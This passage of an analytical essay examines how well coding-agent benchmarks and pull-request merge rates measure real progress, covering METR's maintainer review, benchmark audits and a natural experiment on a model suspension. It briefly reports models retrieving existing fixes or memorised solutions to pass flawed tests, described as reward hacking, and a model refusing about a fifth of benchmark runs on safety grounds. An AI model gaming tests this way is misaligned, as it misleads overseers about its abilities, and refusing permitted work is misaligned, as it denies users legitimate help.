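The maintainers thus accepted about 39% of the agent patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR says that roughly half of the test-passing agent patches were unmergeable even after the adjustment. The averages imply that the unmergeable share was slightly more than 40% with the adjustment and about 60% without it. The trade publication LeadDev puts the share at half to two-thirds, depending on the model, evidently based on the unadjusted rates.

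METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they approved a failing patch for only one issue. METR hadn't chosen these patches at random, but correcting for this error rate barely changed the results.

### How much depends on the 68%

The human baseline comes from only 47 patches, and METR's standard error doesn't include the baseline's uncertainty. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end. The gap would disappear only if the baseline were as low as 39%.

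Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers are inconsistent in only one direction. It treats them as sometimes refusing a good patch but never accepting a bad one. If they also accept some bad ones, the relation is:

share accepted = share good × 68% + share bad × chance of accepting a bad patch

If maintainers accepted 10% of bad patches, a 39% acceptance rate for the passing agent patches would mean that about half of those patches were good, instead of the 58% that simple division gives. In this respect, METR's adjustment is generous to the agents.

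Other features of the study may have biased its results against the models. The maintainers knew that some of the patches came from humans, and they could have recognized changes their own project had merged. If that made them accept more human patches, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The maintainers also saw each issue several times with different models' patches, but METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient over time.

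Many of the refused human patches needed only small changes. Maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. When METR repeated the analysis counting any patch rated at least 80% as accepted, the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points. About 59% of the agent patches that passed the tests evidently met this looser standard, still well below the 85% for human patches. Disagreement over small details therefore explains only part of the gap.

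### Why maintainers refused patches that passed

The maintainers could choose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR put rejections without a documented reason in a fourth group.

Maintainers refused some code for quality problems that might seem minor to an outsider, but they also found functional faults in code that had passed every test. A test suite checks only the cases its writers included. If the tests for a bug try only one input, a patch that handles just that input can pass while the bug remains for all the others.

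The mix of reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them, but maintainers rejected them over quality, so the acceptance rate hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. According to METR, GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Anthropic models.

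METR's maintainers had to give a verdict on every patch and a reason for each refusal. These reasons are far more informative than those researchers can recover from public pull requests, where many closures have no explanation.

### Weak evidence on the trend

The benchmark scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level. Without GPT-5, which wasn't the best model on the benchmark when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

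The three projects also disagree about the trend, though not about the gap:

| Project | Average gap (points) | Difference in yearly gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 |

In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate appears to have risen faster than the benchmark score. METR calls its evidence on the rate of improvement weak, and the scikit-learn figures support that assessment.

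The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a stronger conclusion from the same data, that merge rates had not improved since early 2025. It compared three descriptions of the maintainers' results: a rising line, a single step up, and no change. For each one, it left out an LLM, predicted that LLM's acceptance rate from the others and measured the squared error. The error was smallest for no change (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the rising line (0.0129).

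With only five models, though, a flat line can beat a sloped one because there are too few points to estimate a slope. The post acknowledges that there may have been a step up in late 2024, yet the flat line also beat the step. The test didn't detect an improvement its author thinks likely, so it is weak evidence that no later improvement happened.

METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both numbers are rough because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but the large difference between them is consistent with the main result.

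### Limits of METR's study

The models had one attempt at each patch and no chance to respond to comments. Maintainers in this study refused a patch by requesting changes, which on public GitHub often happens before a merge. METR's result is therefore best understood as the share of patches that maintainers would merge as submitted. METR says better prompting might fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that the models can't write mergeable code.

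The closest public equivalent is the share of pull requests merged with only one commit. Claude Code reached 86% of the human rate by this measure in Watanabe and colleagues' matched sample. METR's agents reached only 58% on patches that had passed the tests. Private corrections and self-merging may have raised Claude Code's figure.

The maintainers also lacked the automated checks of a normal review, because the old versions of the repositories no longer supported them, though METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR asked them to overlook missing tests and removed stray debugging files from the patches, both of which helped the agents.

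The tasks in METR's sample were also small, with human patches that changed about 17 lines on average, and they came from three long-established projects with their own conventions. The results may not apply to a young project with one developer, or to a pull request that adds a large feature.

The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out that much of the enthusiasm for coding agents at the time of publication was about newer models. It also reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, thinks fast progress soon closes even large performance gaps. He may be right, but METR's *Notes* lists no repeat of the study with newer models, so the gap for current models is unknown.

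### What each measure captures

SWE-bench starts from an issue that a project has already decided to fix, so the agent doesn't have to work out whether anyone wants the change or has already made it. METR had maintainers judge the code, but it kept the same tasks and paid the maintainers by the hour, whereas a volunteer on public GitHub can leave a pull request unread.

| What can affect the result | Benchmark tests | METR's maintainers | Merges on public GitHub |
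|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the code works | As far as the tests cover it | Yes | If somebody checks |
| Whether it is readable and fits the project | No | Yes | If somebody reviews it |
| Whether the project wants the change | No | No | Yes |
| Whether other work has already solved the problem | No | No | Yes |
| Whether anyone revises the code after feedback | No | No | Yes |
| Whether the operator can merge it alone | No | No | Yes |

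Of the factors in the last four rows, unwanted and duplicate changes lower a public merge rate, while revision and self-merging raise it. An agent's merge rate can therefore be above or below its benchmark score even when both numbers are correct.

Every task in the benchmark requires a code change, so it doesn't test whether agents recognize when none is needed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applying the correct fix before the agent started, so the right response was to leave the program's code alone. Even with the project's history available and the fix in the latest commit, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

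Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first, and to change nothing if it was already fixed, raised the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone from 65.0% to 80.5%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 60.5% to 88.5%. Telling the agents only to reproduce the bug didn't help, which suggests that they need to know that changing nothing counts as success.

But the same instruction made agents more likely to leave code unchanged when it still needed work. When Gloaguen and colleagues applied a faulty fix instead of the correct one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly made no change in 70.7% of cases with the plain prompt and 81.3% with the new one.

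Ordinary SWE-bench scores don't reveal this problem. Merge records might, since projects close some agent pull requests because other work has made them unnecessary. In some of those cases, though, the agent probably started before the competing fix existed.

### Turning reviewers' demands into tests

Li and colleagues called for benchmarks that also measure how well a change fits into a real project. One difficulty is that maintainers' judgment is slow, expensive and, as the 68% shows, not very consistent. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this problem by turning demands from real code reviews into automated tests.

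One such demand comes from Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor wanted to let users leave certain extra fields out of the program's output. The first version worked, but a reviewer objected that it changed a public interface that other programs relied on, and suggested adding a new parameter instead. Separate tests can check whether the fields disappear and whether the old interface still works.

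The researchers used a language model to extract such demands from the reviews of merged pull requests. They then looked for other projects where a similar demand would make sense and had an agent plant a bug there. Each task has a functional test for the bug and a separate constraint test for the reviewer's demand. It also has two sample fixes, one that passes only the functional test and one that passes both. These show that the bug can be fixed with or without meeting the demand.

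SWE-Gate contains 303 tasks in 75 Python repositories. The table gives the results when the agent received the demand in writing along with the issue.

| Model | Passed the functional test | Also met the demand | Share of passing fixes that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 35.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 53.6% |
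| All four | 644 | 423 | 34.3% |

In a second run, the agents saw only the issue. The published rates imply that 706 fixes passed the functional test and 346 of them, or 49%, broke the unstated demand. This run is closer to METR's setting, where the models also had to guess what maintainers would want. Stating the demand helped agents meet it, but the number of fixes that passed the functional test fell from 706 to 644, perhaps because an extra requirement makes the task harder. Each model tried each task once per setting, so some of the difference could be chance.

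The similarity between the 49% and METR's "roughly half" is a coincidence. SWE-Gate includes only tasks with a requirement that a natural fix can violate. The share of fixes that violate it therefore depends on this selection, and doesn't estimate how often agents' patches would disappoint a reviewer in ordinary work.

The demands also cover only some of what reviewers ask for. He and colleagues filtered out requests about naming, formatting, documentation and tests, as well as anything too vague to check automatically. About half of the remaining tasks concern how a program reports errors. In one, the agent must make a data library raise an error for an unsupported type of data, and the demand is that the message names the type. SWE-Gate leaves out much of what METR's maintainers would call poor code quality, and it doesn't measure whether anyone wants the change.

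The FrontierCode benchmark takes more of the maintainers' judgment into account. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Cognition, the company behind Devin, published it in June 2026 after more than 20 maintainers from 36 repositories specified what they would require before merging. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest subset, with 13.4%. A score on the hardest tasks is weak evidence about typical ones, so Hyrax goes too far in concluding that maintainers would reject 86.6% of the model's pull requests.

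### The present standing of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some of the tests reject correct solutions, and models have seen some of the solutions in training.

Each task has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. The second set should pass both before and after the fix, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

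The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. An agent can fix the issue and still fail because it gave its function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers only one of the three problems that the original pull request solved, but the tests check all three.

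The audit covered only tasks that a strong model found difficult. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, which is already more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, had estimated earlier. If models could never solve those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9% by February 2026.

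METR's side check found only one issue in 27 where maintainers approved a patch that the tests had rejected. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because the two measured different things. An unfair test affects METR's result only if it rejects a model's patch that maintainers would have accepted, and many patches that fail an unfair test may have other faults. With only 27 issues, the true share could also be well above one in 27.

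Exposure to a task or its fix during training can help a model pass even unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning drew on information about a later version of Django that includes the parameter. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID.

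Earlier exposure to the benchmark's fixes could widen or narrow the gap METR found between passing tests and satisfying maintainers, so it may account for some of that gap. A model that remembers a parameter's name can pass a test with code that a maintainer would reject, but one that remembers the whole human fix would do well on both measures.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Old scores are still useful for comparing models whose scores were far apart in 2024 and 2025, but a difference of a few points between recent models could reflect differences in their training data.

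In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It had found fewer and milder signs of training exposure there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. It later audited SWE-bench Pro's tasks as well. Five engineers reviewed each task that an automated search had flagged, and they were more likely than the automated reviewers to call a task broken.

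## Whether a better model raises the merge rate

Most agents' merge rates did not rise steadily in 2025, although they should rise with better models if they measure an agent's ability. In 2026, researchers compared the same developers' merge rates with and without a stronger model, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Trends in 2025

Pinna and colleagues calculated weekly merge rates for the agent pull requests in their sample and fitted a straight line for each agent. Only Devin's rate rose consistently, by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks. Devin's line explains about a third of the variation between weeks (R² = 0.34). A smoothed curve rises from roughly 60% to 80%, but Devin's overall rate in the last 11 weeks was only 68.0%, so weeks with few pull requests and high merge rates may make the rise look steeper than it was.

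The other agents' rates stayed roughly level. Pinna and colleagues had only 11 to 19 active weeks of data for each of them, which is little time for a better model to be released and affect the rate.

The statistical model that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues fitted to Python repositories also gives an adjusted merge rate for each quarter of a repository's agent activity. The rates are 65.4%, 63.7%, 68.2% and 67.7%, and none of the differences is statistically significant. But one project's second quarter might fall in June and another's in October, and the agents may have run different models in those months. The comparison is therefore a better test of whether a project's experience with agents affects the merge rate than of whether a better model does.

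They also pooled the repositories and divided each agent's whole period of use into quarters. The merge rates of Claude Code and Copilot rose, those of Codex and Cursor fell, and Devin's had no consistent trend. Codex's fall between the second and third quarters was statistically significant, though the test ignores differences between repositories. The cause was probably a change in its users, repositories or tasks, since it seems unlikely that Codex got worse at programming in those months.

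### What else changes when a model improves

A better model can attract new users, so merge rates before and after its release may cover different people and projects. Robbes and colleagues found that adoption of coding agents across 26,883 projects sped up in late February 2025, in mid-May and again at the start of 2026. They consider the last increase consistent with the release of stronger models in late 2025.

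The mix of repositories can greatly affect the merge rate. Qi and colleagues found that, among performance fixes, each ten-percentage-point increase in a repository's earlier merge rate for agent pull requests multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.30. If a fix had a 50% chance of acceptance in a repository that had merged half of its earlier agent pull requests, a similar fix would have about a 69% chance in one that had merged 80%.

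People also change what they ask agents to do. The Kiln project merged an early Codex pull request, which addressed a narrow test configuration issue, within about a day. A later one made a broad change and took about two weeks. A developer closed another after five weeks because it was still incomplete. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that Codex may have adapted poorly as projects evolved, but the later tasks also seem to have been harder.

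The way people review agent pull requests also changes over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% of their earlier reviews to 36.8% of their later ones. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers became less careful out of habit, but they did not measure whether the agents' code had improved, and either change could raise a merge rate.

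Company records have the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers opened about 12% more pull requests a month when they started using AI, and the increase grew as they gained experience. Three new Claude models came out during that time, but the logs didn't record which model anyone used, and the researchers couldn't separate the models' effects.

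### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off every customer's access, which returned on 1 July. In a November 2026 preprint, Hua uses the interruption as a natural experiment, because an outside decision changed the model while the developers and their projects stayed the same. During the cutoff, the strongest Claude model available was Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

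Claude Code adds a line naming the model to its commits, and some pull request descriptions repeat it. Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who had opened pull requests naming Opus 4.8 but none naming Fable 5.

Hua's method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups change. Suppose Fable 5 users merge 94% of their pull requests within seven days while they have the model and 91% after losing it. Over the same days, the control group's rate falls from 92% to 90%. The control group didn't lose access to a model, so its two-point fall must have some other cause, such as a holiday. Subtracting that from the Fable 5 users' three-point fall leaves one point, the estimated effect of losing the model. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the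 suspension.

Hua divided the pull requests into four phases by the date they were opened, leaving out the days just after each switch.

| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Access to Fable 5 | Share of the users' pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 26 May to 9 June | Not yet released | none |
| P1 | 9 to 12 June | Yes | 82.3% |
| P2 | 15 to 30 June | Suspended | 0.9% |
| P3 | 2 to 15 July | Restored | 26.9% |

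The statistical model is:

merged within 7 days (1 or 0) = developer effect + day effect + β₀ × P0 + β₁ × P1 + β₃ × P3 + error

The developer effect removes lasting differences between people, such as some merging nearly everything they open. The day effect removes anything that affects everyone on the same date. P0, P1 and P3 each equal 1 for a Fable 5 user's pull request from the corresponding phase and 0 otherwise. The suspension has no term, so each β is the difference between the users' merge rate in that phase and their rate during the suspension, adjusted for the control group's changes.

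The main estimate is the average of the two phases with access:

effect of access = (β₁ + β₃) ÷ 2

The result was +1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The data are consistent with no effect, a small loss or a gain of up to about four points.

β₀ serves as a check, because nobody had Fable 5 in P0 or P2 and the two phases should look alike. The estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1). This could be chance, but it is larger than the main estimate, so the groups can drift apart by more than 1.4 points when the model hasn't changed.

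### Short access and partial use

One objection is that the users had little exposure to Fable 5. They had it for only three days at first and named it in only 26.9% of their pull requests after it returned. Averaged over the two phases, use was about 54 percentage points higher than during the suspension. Hua therefore divides the estimate by 0.54, which gives an effect of about +2.7 points for a pull request that used Fable 5. The interval widens to between −2.6 and +8.0 points, so a fairly large benefit remains possible.

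Hua's separate estimates for the two phases imply that the merge rate was about 0.7 percentage points above the suspension level in P1 and 2.2 points above it in P3. If Fable 5 had caused the rise, we would expect the larger gain in P1, when developers used it three times as often as in P3. Chance could easily explain why P3 had the larger gain, but the pattern doesn't suggest that the model has a real benefit that looks small only because developers rarely used it.

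Both phases were also unusual. In the first three days, 16.5% of the users' pull requests had a Claude line, compared with 6.7% during the suspension, which suggests a burst of experimentation. The July phase included a US holiday, came just after the release of Claude Sonnet 5, and began while Anthropic still capped subscribers' use of Fable 5 at half of their weekly allowance.

The estimate depends more on some of the 297 developers than on others. Only 84 of them opened a pull request with a Claude line during the suspension, and one developer's custom text appears on more than a quarter of the group's pull requests from July. Counting at most 20 pull requests per developer raised the estimate to +3.6 points (−1.1 to +8.3).

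Hua also repeated the analysis on all the developers' pull requests, including those that didn't name a model, and found a change of +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). Giving each developer equal weight in this larger sample produced the only statistically significant gain among the checks, +3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). But Fable 5's name appears on only 14% of the sample's pull requests from P1 and 2% of those from P3, so the model is unlikely to have caused such a large rise.

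### Five upgrades to newer models

Hua's second analysis covers model upgrades between April and September 2026. For each release, it compares what the same developers merged using the old model the week before with what they merged using the new one the week after.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Developers who switched | Change in 7-day merge rate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
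|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | 115 | −4.1 | −9.7 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | 113 | −0.1 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | 404 | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | 458 | −1.7 | −5.9 to +2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | 118 | −3.5 | −7.8 to +0.9 |
| All five | | 1,208 | −0.9 | −1.9 to +0.2 |

The combined estimate of −0.9 gives more weight to the more precise results. The intervals imply that the upgrades from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 and from Opus 4.8 to 5 carry about 85% of the weight. The Sonnet upgrade, which had the largest benchmark gain, carries only about 6%, so the estimate is weak evidence of how an 18-point gain affects the merge rate.

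Hua examined eight upgrades but left out three. Two had too few switching developers of the kind needed for a further test, and Hua had already looked at the data for the third. With all eight included, the estimated change is −0.4 points (−1.4 to +0.6), so leaving out the three doesn't explain the absence of a gain.

These developers chose when to switch, so this part is not a natural experiment. The share of their pull requests that were in their own repositories also rose, from 64.3% before the upgrades to 74.5% afterwards, but adjusting for this left the estimate at −0.9 points. Merge rates also fell slightly among developers who didn't switch, and subtracting their change gives −1.1 points (−3.1 to +0.9). The small decline is weak evidence that newer models did worse, particularly because Claude Code had a quality problem in the week after the Opus 4.7 release.

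The five upgrades may also have come after the biggest improvement. One commenter discussing the Entropic Thoughts post, which argued that METR's data show no progress since early 2025, placed a noticeable jump around Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Hua's combined estimate starts with the switch from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. It leaves out three upgrades, including the switch from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, for which the estimate of +1.7 points (−5.2 to +8.5) comes from just 54 developers.

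### Harder tasks for stronger models

Developers may save their hardest tasks for the strongest model, which would lower its merge rate. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, 89.2% of pull requests naming Fable 5 were merged within seven days, compared with 91.7% of those naming Opus 4.8. When Hua compared the models only within the same developer and repository, the gap shrank from 2.6 percentage points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from differences in which developers used each model and in which repositories.

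The suspension analysis avoids part of this problem because it counts every pull request with a Claude line that the users opened in each phase, whichever model wrote it. Moving a hard task from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 on the same day doesn't change that total. But the estimate would still be too low if developers attempted harder work only while they had Fable 5, or gave their hardest tasks to another company's agent during the suspension.

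Hua looked for such changes in the pull request descriptions. After the upgrades, the length of the descriptions, the number of files they mentioned and the share announcing a new feature didn't change significantly compared with descriptions from developers who hadn't switched. These are crude signs of difficulty, since a subtle bug can have a short description. In a sample from developers who used both models, pull requests naming Fable 5 changed about 16% more lines, but the interval runs from 9% fewer to 48% more.

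### How much a gain on SWE-Bench Pro means

Hua relies on SWE-Bench Pro to show that the newer models were better. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes the benchmark as a harder test inspired by SWE-bench, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. With that many tasks, the uncertainty from chance alone puts Fable 5's 10.8-point lead between about 6 and 15 points.

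Many of the benchmark's tasks have serious faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, and others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. An independent auditor who commented on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

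High scores on a benchmark with so many faulty tasks are suspicious. Anthropic reported 89.9% for Opus 5.5. If that score covers the same 731 tasks, the model passed at least 126 of the 200 that OpenAI's first review found broken. Only about 30 of the 200 had tests that checked too little. For most of its passes on the others, the model must have guessed, remembered or looked up something missing from the task. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful solutions, though Jain works for Cursor, which sells a competing agent.

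Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was smaller on other tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index in June 2026. On the revised index, Claude Code scored 77 points with Fable 5 and 73 with Opus 4.8. According to Hua, the lead was 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, mainly because Fable 5 refused about a fifth of its runs on safety grounds and Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 was probably better at programming, but users may have gained less from it than its 10.8-point lead suggests.

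### Little extra work, or the wrong measure?

Hua's preferred explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that older models could already handle. Hua cites an Anthropic survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, in which more than half said they could fully hand off at most a fifth of their work. If so, a model that can solve harder problems would help little with the everyday work that developers delegate.

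Automated checks, which don't depend on anyone's decision to merge, support this reading. Of the pull requests that ran checks, 19% had at least one failure, so there was room to improve. After the upgrades, that share changed by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0).

The evidence on the amount of work is less precise. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. That interval includes a 10% increase, which would matter to most employers, so the paper's title, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, overstates this result.

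The other reading is that a ceiling effect kept the merge rate from showing an improvement. In the week before an upgrade, developers who later switched had 94.5% of their pull requests merged within seven days, and 83.8% of these developers had every one merged, so their rate couldn't rise however good the new model was.

A large enough gain would be detectable despite the ceiling. If a new model had halved the unmerged share, the rate would have risen by about 2.7 points, which is more than the upper limit of any of Hua's intervals for the combined upgrades. But this assumes that the unmerged pull requests failed because of the model, and developers would still close experiments and duplicates however good the code was. The ceiling is a bigger problem for the suspension, because the users had about 92% of all their pull requests merged during that phase. The rate could have risen by only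 about eight points, roughly the same as Hua's upper limit of +8.0 for a pull request that used Fable 5.

Hua also examined outcomes with more room to improve. About three quarters of the pull requests were merged within an hour, and that share didn't change with access to Fable 5 or after the upgrades. Among developers who had at least one unmerged pull request before an upgrade, the merge rate changed by −1.3 points relative to those who didn't switch (−6.9 to +4.3). Neither result suggests a hidden gain, but the second is imprecise, and how quickly pull requests are merged may depend more on habit than on code quality.

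Pull request authors made almost all the merges themselves, so the merge rate mainly reflects whether a developer considered the work finished. A developer might spend an hour correcting code from Opus 4.8 and five minutes correcting code from Fable 5, then merge both. The merge rate would be 100% either way and would not reflect the time saved. The upgrades had no clearly different effect on pull requests by outside contributors (+0.2 points, −3.5 to +3.8), but these contributors mostly merged their own work too.

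Data on reverts, in which a later pull request undoes a merged one, are also inconclusive. Only 17 of the 5,878 merged pull requests in the suspension analysis were reverted within 30 days, and the share was 0.30% for both models. Hua's method also misses faults that developers corrected in other ways.

A better model could affect the merge rate more where the decision is less predictable. In Qi and colleagues' data, the deleted-line share was strongly related to acceptance in repositories that merged some agent pull requests and rejected others, but had no clear relation to it in repositories that rarely merged any. Hua's developers merged nearly everything, so better code could have changed few outcomes.

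The ceiling and the self-merges therefore seem more likely to explain the flat merge rate, although the unchanged check failures suggest that any improvement in this everyday work was modest. METR's method, in which maintainers judge patches without knowing who wrote them, avoids both problems. Applying it to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on the same tasks would show whether maintainers accept more of the stronger model's code.
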